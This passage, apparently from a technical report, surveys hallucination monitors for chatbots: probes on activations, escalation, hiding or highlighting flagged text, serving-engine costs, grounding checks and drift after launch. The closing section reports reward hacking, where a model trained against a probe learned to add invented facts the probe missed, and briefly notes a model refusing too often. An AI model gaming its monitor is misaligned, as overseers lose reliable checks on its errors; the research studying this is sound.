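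Another idea is to push the model's activations away from the pattern that the probe associates with hallucination. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tried three ways of doing this on medical questions, and none reduced hallucination. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that pushes in opposite directions had opposite effects in Qwen2.5-7B, but describes the test as a pilot on one model and one dataset. A signal that detects hallucinations therefore may not help prevent them.

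### Passing the question on

Escalation keeps the cheaper model's answers to most questions and sends the flagged ones to a stronger model or a person. The earlier chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and flags 25, of which 15 are wrong. If the operator sends those 25 questions to a model that costs ten times as much and answers 80% of them correctly, the total rises to 90 right answers at 3.5 times the original cost. Sending every question to the stronger model would cost ten times the original amount. If a person instead spends five minutes on each flagged question, the review takes about two hours for every 100 questions the chatbot receives.

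The 80% figure has to be measured on flagged questions. These are harder than average, so the stronger model's general accuracy would be too high an estimate. Five wrong answers never reach the stronger model because the monitor didn't flag them.

A stronger model can also decide when to intervene. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) compared ways of finding reasoning steps that contradicted an image. Methods that used a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of at most 31% for these faulty steps, while Claude 3.7 reached 98%. The researchers had little training data for the smaller model's detectors, so a gap this large may not recur elsewhere. The result still supports a two-stage arrangement, in which a lightweight probe flags doubtful passages at a low threshold and a stronger model checks them before the system changes anything.

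### Removing a passage or making it vague

In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 IBM employees played journalists writing biographies with AI help. Each read four biographies by ChatGPT, with an average of 43% of the facts wrong. One group saw the plain text, a second saw the false facts highlighted, and a third saw the true facts highlighted. For a fourth group, the researchers replaced each false passage with "[..]", and for a fifth they made it vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

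Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5.

| Treatment of false content | Trust in the AI | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia | Perceived correctness | Perceived completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% | 3.15 | 3.45 |
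| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| Left plain, true content highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| Made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Trust was significantly higher when the false content was removed or made vague than in the other three groups. Participants' willingness to use the system didn't differ significantly between groups. They judged statements better in those two groups than when errors were highlighted, but neither group did significantly better than the one shown plain text. The paper's conclusion that both methods calibrate trust better than plain text is therefore too strong. The differences in completeness and in use of the Wikipedia link could also be due to chance.

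The poor result for highlights is surprising, because participants could have judged every fact correctly by rejecting exactly the highlighted ones. They may not have understood or believed the highlights, whereas readers need no special knowledge to benefit when an error is removed.

Human annotators rather than a monitor decided which facts were false, and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a monitor hides true content or leaves errors in place. A biography had 34 facts on average, about 15 of them false. A monitor with 72% recall and a 10% false positive rate would remove about 11 false facts and two true ones. Of the 21 facts that remained, about four, or nearly one in five, would be false, and nothing would mark them as such. If readers gave this text the same extra trust they gave the researchers' cleaned-up version,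 much of that trust would be misplaced.

Vaguer wording must also be broad enough to include the truth. If the move took place in 1948, "in the 1950s" is still false. Do and Geyer suggest more abstraction for content that is badly wrong, but point out that decisions such as medical ones may need precise facts. A nurse, for example, needs to know the exact dose of a drug, so "a moderate dose" doesn't help.

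In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) highlighted doubtful steps in mathematical solutions instead of deleting them, because deleting a step often leaves the solution incoherent.

### Hiding doubt or showing it

Hiding doubtful content makes an answer cleaner, but highlighting it lets readers decide what to believe, at the expense of more effort. If 64% of a monitor's flags are right, as in the earlier example with a 20% base rate, deleting 100 flagged details removes 64 errors and 36 true facts. If the product highlights those details instead and readers check one in four, they settle about 25 and have to guess about the other 75, of which 48 are wrong.

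The case for hiding flagged text is that most readers won't check it, and some can't, such as a driver listening to a voice assistant. Readers may also find it odd to receive text that the system has flagged as wrong. Do and Geyer cite a study of AI code suggestions by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which programmers wondered why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes and thought it shouldn't show them.

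On the other hand, the reader may be better able to judge a flagged claim than the monitor. A historian may recognise a flagged date as correct, and a lawyer who sees that a citation is doubtful learns that the argument resting on it may have no support. Readers can also learn about the model from its errors. Seeing 15 highlighted errors in a biography suggests that the model has little reliable information about that person, but readers lose most of this evidence if the system removes or rewrites the errors.

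Hiding therefore suits minor details, readers who can't check, and monitors that rarely flag true content. When a missing fact could change a decision, the product should show that something is in doubt. Do and Geyer exclude high-stakes decisions that need human oversight from their recommendation to hide.

Asking users to check a flagged answer is only reasonable if the flag helps them do it. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant described a score of around 50% as a reason to "really dig". Others complained that they couldn't tell how the system had determined its certainty, or that its certainty didn't always match the quality of the answers.

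### Who should set the threshold?

Wu and colleagues represent the harm of an error with a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 75%, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. Users can more easily say whether they agree with that trade-off than choose a cutoff for a probe score.

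One way to let users choose t is to put it in the model's instructions. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this rule and many values of t, its refusals barely changed with the setting, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They got better results by training the model to state its confidence and having software withhold answers below the user's cut-off, which the user can change without retraining. On hard competition problems, applying cut-offs in this way improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

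Some models respond to a confidence threshold in their instructions, though less exactly than software applies a cut-off. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, so when the threshold rose by 10 points, its confidence had to rise by about 15 to keep the refusal rate the same.

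Without instructions, Gemma tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. If that confidence was calibrated, the model behaved as if a wrong answer were only 0.6 times as bad as a right one was good. A product without a threshold setting still has an implicit threshold, which may not be one the operator or the user would have chosen.

### Do people want the controls?

There is little evidence that users want to set a threshold themselves, and even less that they choose well. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports the views of eight people who had used an AI system to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Four wanted a higher threshold and one wanted a lower one, yet six opposed a slider for adjusting it. The researchers suggest two or three tested presets instead. Results from eight people doing specialist work are weak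 evidence about chatbot users, but casual users have even less reason to study a monitor's error rates.

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, describes a tool for detecting meeting requests in e-mails, with a slider that let users choose between more false alarms and more missed requests. Users soon notice both kinds of mistake in their inbox, so they can learn where to set the slider. But they may never discover the hallucinations that a chatbot's monitor misses, and if they notice only the false alarms, they will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

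Villavicencio and colleagues let participants who saw word-level scores choose which words to highlight. They don't report in their main results how people used this control, and the experiment can't show whether it helped because everyone with word-level scores had it.

A single setting would also not suit every question. The museum visitor and the nurse in the earlier examples need very different thresholds, and one person may ask both kinds of question in the same afternoon. An operator could set cautious defaults for medical and legal questions and less sensitive ones for games and casual chat, which would also match where people surveyed by Warren and colleagues most wanted to know about low confidence. The product would have to recognise the subject of each question. A question about herbal tea during pregnancy may look casual, so doubtful cases should get the cautious default.

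Where errors are dangerous, the operator could also let users make the setting stricter but not looser. Someone who turned off warnings while writing a story would then still see them when asking about a drug dose. The restriction would frustrate a pharmacist who wants to see everything the model wrote, so users need a way to reveal text that a strict default withholds.

### Revealing hidden text and reporting wrong flags

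Do and Geyer suggest letting readers see hidden content by moving the mouse over the answer. On a phone, a tap could do the same. Either way, readers have to know that something is missing, and silent removal would leave phone users nothing to tap. Most of the six people the researchers interviewed about the design preferred the short mark "[..]" to silent removal or a longer note.

The revealed text should keep its warning, or readers may take it for an ordinary part of the answer. Do and Geyer didn't test the feature, but the low use of source links suggests that few people would open hidden text, so the default would determine what most readers see.

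A reader who knows a flagged detail is right also needs a quick way to dismiss the flag. In the sleep study, people who wanted a higher threshold complained that deleting false marks slowed them down, and one preferred adding a few missed awakenings by hand. A single tap could restore the text for that reader and send the operator a report. The reader should be able to specify in the report whether the detail is true or appears in the supplied document, because a monitor that checks summaries can correctly flag a true statement that the document doesn't contain. The operator should verify the report before changing the flag for anyone else, since the reader may have believed the model's error.

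## Running a monitor inside a live service

A passenger asks an airline's chatbot what a second suitcase costs. The server fetches the airline's baggage page, which lists the fee as €60, and sends the page and the question to a language model. The model processes this input in one pass, then writes its answer one token at a time: "A second suitcase costs €40." The server sends each token to the passenger's phone as soon as it is generated, and logs the exchange.

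The airline could catch the wrong fee at three points. A probe inside the model can score "€40" as the model writes it. A second model can read the text as it arrives. Another program can compare the finished answer with the baggage page. The table gives rough figures from different systems on different hardware.

| | Probe inside the model | Second model reading the text | Check on the finished answer |
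|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Under 0.5% per token | 60–198 ms per answer | 76 ms to several seconds |
| Extra computing | Almost none | One pass through another model | Anything from a small classifier to a large judge |
| Access needed | The model's weights and serving software | The text, and the source if there is one | The text, and usually the source |
| If it fails | Can slow or stop everyone's answers | Answers continue without scores | Answers wait, or go out unchecked |

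### What a built-in probe costs

Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group built a probe into SGLang and vLLM, two serving engines, which are programs that run a model for many users at once. The probe, described in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), scores each token for hallucination and harmful content. In their speed test, every request had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The probe lengthened the gap between tokens by 0.18% when the server handled one request at a time and by 0.45% when it handled 32. It had no clear effect on the wait for the first token unless it also scored the input, which added about 1% to 2%.

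The probe's speed was more impressive than its ability to detect hallucinations. Its AUC averaged 0.80 on pre-written answers and 0.73 on answers the model wrote during the test, though the two tests used different questions.

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes on Llama 2 7B. The slowest took 6.7 ms for an answer that the model took 4.33 seconds to write, or 0.15% of the writing time. Each probe ran once per answer, so these figures don't show how long it would take to score every token.

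Some designs add much more delay. *HIVE* (2026) describes a detector for a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Recording the activations added 9.8% to the generation time, and the model that then judged the recorded evidence took another 1.7 seconds.

What a detector's reported time includes also matters. The most accurate probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed had an AUC of 0.751 and took 111 ms per prompt. The only method that beat guessing in less than 10 ms took 2 ms, but its AUC was 0.615. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 ms per token, so a 111 ms detector can't score every token before the next one. But a small classifier shouldn't need 111 ms by itself. Most of that time is probably spent running the model to get the activations, and a built-in probe can reuse the activations the model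 computes as it writes the answer.

### How a built-in probe fails

A serving engine computes the next tokens for many users in a single pass, and the mix of users changes from one step to the next. The monitor therefore has to work out at every step which activations belong to which request. If it gets this wrong, it attaches one user's score to another user's answer.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this matching for vLLM. The paper also reports that for Llama models, vLLM postpones part of a layer's calculation until the next layer, so software that reads the layer's obvious output gets the wrong numbers. A probe given these numbers still returns a score between 0 and 1, so the error isn't visible. The library's release test therefore compares the activations captured in vLLM with those from a simpler engine and requires them to match to within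 0.1%.

*Grounding Probes* reports a similar accident, in which loading a model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.16. An operator can catch such failures by regularly sending the monitor a few answers with known scores.

A slow probe can slow the model down or miss tokens. An inline probe makes the model wait for each score, while an asynchronous one runs alongside it. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe, which took 100 ms per token, on a small model that wrote about 21 tokens a second on a laptop. Running the probe inline cut the model's speed to about 10 tokens a second. Its speed stayed close to normal when the probe ran asynchronously, but the probe processed only about half of the tokens and could easily have missed "€40".

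Khatri has not yet measured the library's overhead on the graphics processors (GPUs) that commercial services use. On the laptop, eight ordinary inline probes added 1.28 ms per token, or 2.7% of the model's time. GPUs produce tokens much faster, so the same probe work would take up a larger share.

The operator can limit how long the model waits for a score, and must then decide whether the answer continues when time runs out (failing open) or stops (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked text would be worse than a cut-off answer. In vLLM, waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the same batch, so with a long time limit, a small fault could slow the service for all users.

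The airline would probably choose to fail open, which means showing the answer even when the monitor can't check it. But then an unchecked answer would look just like one that had passed, which could falsely reassure the passenger. A short note saying that the check did not run would prevent this.

### Probes in commercial products

Google uses activation probes in the public version of Gemini, but to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks rather than hallucinations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probe settles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run, although the error bars were wide.

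The same arrangement could work for hallucinations, though a monitor may perform poorly on long contracts or manuals. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and Kramár and colleagues had to design new types of probe to handle them.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* lists systems from Anthropic and Alibaba that also read a model's activations to detect unsafe content. Ant Group's own probe comes closer to a hallucination monitor in production, because the company has released versions for 29 open models that run in ordinary serving engines. The report describes benchmark tests but not experience with real users.

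### When the operator can't see inside the model

Many companies rent a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, and receive only its text. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) says they can still compare repeated answers to the same question or have a judge model assess the answer. If the provider also returns token probabilities, they can use those too. The paper's sample code for repeated answers requests five extra answers, so a company would pay for six answers for each one it sends.

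Another option is to run the closed model's answer through an open model, the observer, and apply a probe to the observer's activations. Obeso and colleagues tested this by training a probe with adapters on each of five models and using it to score text written by the other four. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's text, so the signs of a hallucination seem to be largely the same across models.

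Using an observer also avoids one drawback of adapters, which could degrade the text a model writes, because the observer doesn't write any text. It does require an extra pass through the observer. A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so an observer with 3 billion parameters adds about 4% to the computation needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text, and one with 14 billion adds about 20%.

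The observer's size also affects accuracy. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that a small observer may lack the knowledge to recognise a correct but obscure fact. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters. If the best closed models of late 2026 contain far more knowledge than the observer, the loss could exceed 0.04.

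An observer that also reads the source depends less on its own knowledge. In *Grounding Probes*, a 3-billion-parameter observer took 60 ms per answer and reached an AUC of 0.879, while a 14-billion-parameter one took 198 ms and reached 0.894. The smaller one seems to offer the better tradeoff between speed and accuracy. A single probe worked for answers from six models, including GPT-4, and leaving one model's answers out of the training data changed the AUC by at most about 0.02.

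At the default threshold of 0.5, the larger observer had a low F1, about 0.40, on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because only about one in ten of those answers contained a hallucination. The software also cuts off everything after 4,096 tokens. Because the answer comes after the source, a long enough document would leave no room for the answer in the observer's input.

### HaluGate, a check in stages

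HaluGate, which the vLLM project released in December 2025, checks finished answers against source material. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* illustrates this with a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model then answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

Before the model answers, HaluGate runs a small classifier on the question to predict whether the answer will need checking, so that the system can skip poems, code and opinions. The classifier was right for 96.4% of the prompts in a validation set, but that set drew on collections in which most prompts are clearly of one kind, such as trivia questions or story prompts. A request that mixes kinds, such as one for a poem that includes real historical dates, would be harder to classify.

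Once the answer is complete, a detector takes the tool's output, the question and the answer as input. It marks each word whose score exceeds 0.8 and joins neighbouring marked words into spans, which in this example are "1950" and "500 meters". A second classifier then compares each span with the tool's output and labels it contradicted, unsupported or supported. HaluGate drops supported spans as false alarms. Both spans in the example are contradictions, which get the highest severity rating.

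The operator can set HaluGate to add a warning to the text, block the answer, or just record the problem. HaluGate can also put its result in the response's headers, which are lines of data that software reads and users don't see. The airline's app could use these to shade the fee or send the answer to a member of staff.

| Step | Typical time | Slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the question | 12 ms | 28 ms |
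| Extract the tool's output | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Mark unsupported words | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Label the marked spans | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These times are for CPUs, without a GPU. By comparison, using GPT-4 as a judge adds two to five seconds, according to vLLM. But the totals in the table are sums of the individual steps, and long documents take much longer. vLLM reports that the detector alone needs about 365 ms for 16,000 tokens, more than twice the slow-case total for the whole system.

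vLLM also reports that skipping questions makes the system 72.2% more efficient, and that about 35% of queries don't need checking. Skipping 35% of the queries should save about 35% of the detection work, so the larger figure must rest on something else.

Accuracy is HaluGate's weaker side. Its word detector misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong, giving an F1 of 59%. The labelling step can remove false alarms, but the full system still misses nearly half of the hallucinations because that step only checks what the detector flagged. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the full system.

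HaluGate also needs something to compare the answer with. If the model writes from memory that Einstein was born in 1900, there is no tool output to check it against. HaluGate then labels the answer as unverified, which is better than treating it as checked.

### Grounding checks from cloud providers

An operator can also buy a source check from its cloud provider. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, Google's service takes less than 500 ms, so a chatbot can use it on every answer. The operator sends the answer with up to 200 facts. The service returns references for the supported parts and a score that rises with the share of claims the facts support.

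The service treats each sentence as one claim, so it would judge "A second suitcase costs €40 and can weigh up to 23 kg" as a whole, even though the fee is wrong and the weight is correct. The overall score may also fall by only about five percentage points when one sentence in twenty is false.

Amazon includes a hallucination check in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the customer must supply a source and the user's question. The check then scores the answer for grounding (whether the source supports it) and relevance (whether it is relevant to the question). In one AWS example, the minimum scores are 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. A user asked about transaction charges and the model wrote about monthly fees, so the relevance score fell below 0.5 and the check blocked the answer.

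AWS processes longer answers in chunks and counts the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is relevant. The older Classic tier doesn't support conversational uses, which rules it out for many chatbots.

AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lets operators choose whether to replace an answer that fails the check with a standard message, or let it through and report the result to their software. The second option suits a trial period, because the airline can count how many good answers the filter would have blocked while passengers still receive them.

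Like any source check, these services miss errors in the source itself, such as an old fee on the baggage page.

### When the user reads faster than the check

Chatbots usually show text as the model writes it, so the passenger may read "€40" before the warning appears. The operator can hold the text back until the check is done, add the warning after the text appears, or retract the text.

Suppose the model writes 40 words a second, the passenger reads four, and a check takes 0.2 seconds. A 400-word answer, in 20-word sentences, takes ten seconds to write. The last column shows how much the passenger could read before a warning about the first sentence appeared.

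| Method | First words appear after | Words read before the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer | 10.2 seconds | 0 |
| Hold back one sentence at a time | 0.7 seconds | 0 |
| Show at once, mark each sentence | no added wait | about 3 |
| Show at once, check at the end | no added wait | about 41 |
| Show at once, search the web for 20 seconds at the end | no added wait | about 120 |

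Holding back one sentence at a time works well in this example. The passenger takes five seconds to read a sentence and the system takes less than one second to prepare the next, so the only noticeable wait is at the start. This method also suits voice assistants, which can't take back words they have already spoken.

The method requires a detector that works on unfinished answers, and *Grounding Probes* tested its observers only on complete ones. A built-in probe can score unfinished answers and lets the service hold back even less text. The probes of Obeso and colleagues mainly target details such as names and dates, which are usually short, so a delay of ten tokens, or a fifth of a second at 50 tokens a second, should often let such a probe score a whole name or date before the user sees it. If a high score is supposed to stop the answer, the delay should be slightly longer, because vLLM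 generates at least one more token after Khatri's library signals it to stop.

HaluGate, by contrast, reports its results in headers, which are sent before the text, so the operator has to hold back the whole answer until the model has finished writing and the check is done. Users who are used to streaming would notice the empty screen during the 5 to 30 seconds that models typically take to write an answer. The check itself adds 76 to 162 ms, which vLLM calls negligible by comparison.

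Late marking keeps the chat fast, and people who read the answer slowly may still see the mark in time. Someone who looks for the fee and closes the app will miss it. With retraction, a reader may also remember a number that is no longer on the screen. Crossing out "€40" and writing "€60" beside it would be clearer than silently replacing the number.

No experiment seems to have compared how readers respond to these methods. Ant Group's researchers built a test of whether detectors react at the right moment, but it covers harmful content, not hallucinations.

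### Alerts and trends

Suppose the airline's chatbot writes 10,000 answers a day with 20 checkable details in each, and 5% of the details are wrong. A monitor with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would raise 26,000 flags a day, 19,000 of them on correct details. At a minute per flag, checking them all would take 433 hours of staff time every day.

People who get this many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, which is called alert fatigue. Research on hallucination monitors doesn't seem to have measured it, but an operator could reduce the number of alerts by sending them to staff only when an answer contradicts the source. It could also group alerts by source page, since fifty wrong answers about suitcase fees probably have a single cause that one person can fix.

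For everything else, trends are more useful than alerts. If π is the true share of wrong details, r the recall and q the false positive rate, the monitor flags a share

f = rπ + q(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (f − q) / (r − q)

With r = 0.7 and q = 0.1, a flag rate of 13% means that 5% of details are wrong. If the flag rate rises to 16%, then 10% are wrong. A rise of three percentage points on the operator's chart can therefore mean that errors have doubled. With a separate chart for each topic, the operator might trace the rise to a new baggage policy.

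The estimate is sensitive to the monitor's error rates. If the false positive rate were really 12%, a flag rate of 13% would mean only 1.7% of details were wrong. The monitor's error rates can also change after launch, for example when the operator updates the model, so people still have to check some answers by hand.

Reviewers need to check unflagged details as well as flagged ones to find errors the monitor misses. Suppose they check random samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged details, and find 27 errors in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged one. If the monitor flags 13% of all details, the estimated error rate is 0.13 × 27% + 0.87 × 2%, or about 5.3%. Flagged details account for 3.5 percentage points of this, so the monitor's estimated recall, the share of all errors it flags, is about 67%.

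But two errors in 100 unflagged details gives a very imprecise estimate. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, which would put recall between 36% and 94%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on unflagged text, although this will feel wasteful because nearly all of that text is correct.

### What to keep in the logs

Human review requires stored conversations, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Storing only the monitor's output doesn't fully protect their privacy. HaluGate's headers contain the flagged words, so if a model invents a diagnosis for a named patient, that diagnosis goes into the log.

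Activations are also sensitive because they derive from what the user wrote, and they take a lot of space to store. For Llama 2 7B, the activations that Salehmohamed and colleagues stored take up about 25 MB per answer, so a million answers would fill about 25 TB. Khatri's library records only the size and format of the activations, and by default it removes the user's prompt before sending results to another server. Khatri also advises operators to disclose what they monitor and to delete the records once they no longer need them.

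A reviewer can't check an answer from its score alone. One compromise is to keep the score, topic and model version for every answer, which is enough for trend charts, but keep the full text only for a small random sample and delete it on a fixed date. Users who report a wrong flag could choose whether to attach their conversation.

### When an early invention spreads

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, e-mail and booking systems. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference on 15 May. In the second step, it writes 14 May in its notes. It then books a flight, a hotel and a taxi for the wrong day, and every later step is consistent with the notes.

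A check on the agent's final report could easily miss the invented date, because the report matches the notes. HaluGate has some protection, since it accepts only tool output as a source. But if the agent saves its notes in a file and later reopens it, the invented date comes back as tool output. To prevent this, the operator has to record which stored text came from outside and which the agent wrote.

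Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 30 steps has a 1% chance of adding a hallucination that the monitor misses, about 26% of tasks will contain at least one. Stopping the task at every flag could interrupt most tasks unnecessarily. If each step has a 10% chance of a false flag, about 96% of tasks would be stopped by one.

It makes more sense for a flag to trigger a second check, such as reopening the conference website, which takes the agent a few seconds. The best times to check are when the agent stores a fact that later steps will use, and just before it does something it can't easily undo, such as paying for a flight. The agent could also store the score next to the fact, so that a doubtful date is still marked as doubtful ten steps later. These precautions are reasonable, but their benefit is unproven, because the tests of Ant Group's probe and of the observers in *Grounding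 Probes* covered single answers, not whole tasks.

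## Keeping the score valid and accountable after launch

Suppose the airline's monitor caught 70% of wrong details in its launch test. Six months later, the chatbot also answers visa questions, some in Spanish, and runs on a newer language model. The monitor may now catch a much smaller share of errors, but the passenger's screen would look the same.

### Why a monitor stops working

The most obvious risk is a change of subject. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, because good results often don't carry over. If the monitor does badly on visa questions, the airline will need new training data. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that about 5,000 labelled examples are enough for a usable detector in a new field.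 That estimate comes from the HaluEval benchmark, where even a crude text comparison does well, so a harder subject may need more.

A probe may also have learned from the start to track something other than the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on prompts that call for a truthful answer. For these prompts, the true answer and the requested answer are always the same, so the probe could be tracking either. If a later prompt calls for a false answer, a probe that tracks the requested answer will do worse than guessing, even if the activations still encode the true one.

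Replacing the language model usually means replacing the probe, because each of the probe's weights applies to a particular activation in a particular model. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their five models. It is harder to predict how further training of the same model will affect a probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used rewards that taught a small model to bluff on logic problems, and a probe fitted before that training could still read the truth from the model's activations. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a probe failed after training that had never targeted it. Because a probe may or may not survive further training, an operator has to test it after every update.

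Better models can also lower a monitor's recall by removing only the errors that are easy to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Sixty vary between attempts, and the monitor catches 80% of them. The other 40 are the same every time, and the monitor catches half. Its recall is 68%. If a new version of the model eliminates 40 of the varying errors, the monitor will catch 36 of the remaining 60, and its recall will fall to 60%. Users are still better off, because the monitor misses 24 errors instead of 32.

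### How many answers to check

The airline should repeat its test whenever it changes the model or adds a subject or language, and otherwise on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Staff would randomly sample details from recent answers and fact-check them without seeing the scores. The airline could then calculate recall, the false positive rate and calibration for each subject and language.

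Recall needs the largest sample because only hallucinations count towards it. To estimate a recall of r to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, the sample must contain about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / E²

hallucinations. For a recall of 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 81. The table shows how many random details staff would have to check to find that many.

| Share of details that are wrong | Details to check, margin of 10 points | Details to check, margin of 5 points |
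|---|---|---|
| 20% | 405 | 1,615 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 6,460 |
| 1% | 8,100 | 32,300 |

Checking 1,620 details at five minutes each takes 135 hours, and the airline would need a sample of that size for every subject it wants to report separately. Sampling flagged and unflagged details separately reduces the number of checks only a little. With a 10% false positive rate and 5% of details wrong, the most efficient split is about 260 flagged and 1,180 unflagged details, or 1,440 in all.

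*HalluPeer* (2026) annotated 1,161 real peer reviews from a machine learning conference and found only 20 hallucinations, too few to measure a detector's recall precisely. Its detector caught all 20, but a detector with a true recall of 83% would still have about a 2.5% chance of doing so. HalluPeer's detector also had a false positive rate of 22.1%. If the hallucinations were in 20 different reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were right.

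If an operator saves time by having a language model do the fact-checking, people still need to check every detail that it marks as a hallucination, along with a sample of the rest. Suppose the labelling procedure of Obeso and colleagues checks 1,000 details, 50 of them wrong. At the error rates they measured, it would mark about 40 of the wrong details and 150 of the correct ones as hallucinations. Measured against these labels, a monitor with a true recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% would appear to have a recall of only 23%, assuming that the labeller and the monitor make unrelated mistakes.

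### When to withdraw the score

The operator should choose a minimum recall before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to excuse a poor result. Suppose the minimum is 60% and the monitor catches nine of 20 errors in Spanish. Recall is then 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 68%. Because that interval includes 60%, the score would stay on screen under a rule that withdraws it only when recall is clearly below the minimum, but not under a rule that shows it only when recall is clearly above the minimum.

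The stricter rule suits drug doses and legal citations, although it requires a larger sample. The looser rule may be good enough for casual questions. Under either rule, the product should not display a score for a new language model until the monitor passes its test. The product should also tell users when it has switched the score off.

### When the score becomes a training target

Once an operator has a working monitor, an obvious next step is to train the language model to get lower hallucination scores. This is attractive partly because it is cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards with probes for the first 300 steps of training. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the facts with web search would have cost about $344,000.

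But a model can get low scores either by answering accurately or by making errors that the monitor misses. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 70. If training eliminates 90% of the caught errors and none of the others, 37 errors remain. The monitor now flags seven errors instead of 70, a 90% drop, while total errors have fallen by only 63%. The monitor's recall has dropped from 70% to 19%, even though the model hasn't learned any new way to avoid detection.

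This makes the training detector a poor measure of the result. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports that training cut a small Qwen model's share of hallucinated answers from 85.5% to 37.7%, as measured by a detector trained on the same data. The paper acknowledges that this is not a fully independent test.

A reward can also rise sharply even if the model's first answers improve only a little. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), a model answered questions about images, received a detector's feedback and revised its answers. The hallucination reward rose from about 0.14 to above 0.90, while the hallucination rate in first answers fell only from about 90% to 80%. The model had mostly become better at revising, so a product that switched off the detector would lose much of the benefit.

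The same is true of the system built by Prasad and colleagues, which produced 58% fewer hallucinations with the monitor running but only 10% fewer without it. Their results are still the best evidence that a probe can keep working after this kind of training. The probes that graded the model's corrections read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. After training, the probes chose good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, although this check used only one training run.

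Probes that played no part in the reward checked the trained model's answers for hallucinations. The probes caught 56% to 61% of the hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of their flags were right. The model made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. Prasad and colleagues call the finding on probe survival "only a first data point".

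Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a much worse result from a probe in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies, rewarding the number of facts as well as accuracy and quality. The model learned to add invented facts, and penalising the text that a probe flagged did not stop it. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned. A strong language model judge with a low threshold for flagging did suppress the invented facts.

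Two differences may explain why the probes performed so differently. Wong's reward function favored including more facts, which gave the model a strong incentive to invent them despite the probe. Wong's probe also read the activations of the model in training, whereas Prasad's reward probes read those of a frozen copy. Neither study varied only one of these factors, so it isn't clear which matters more.

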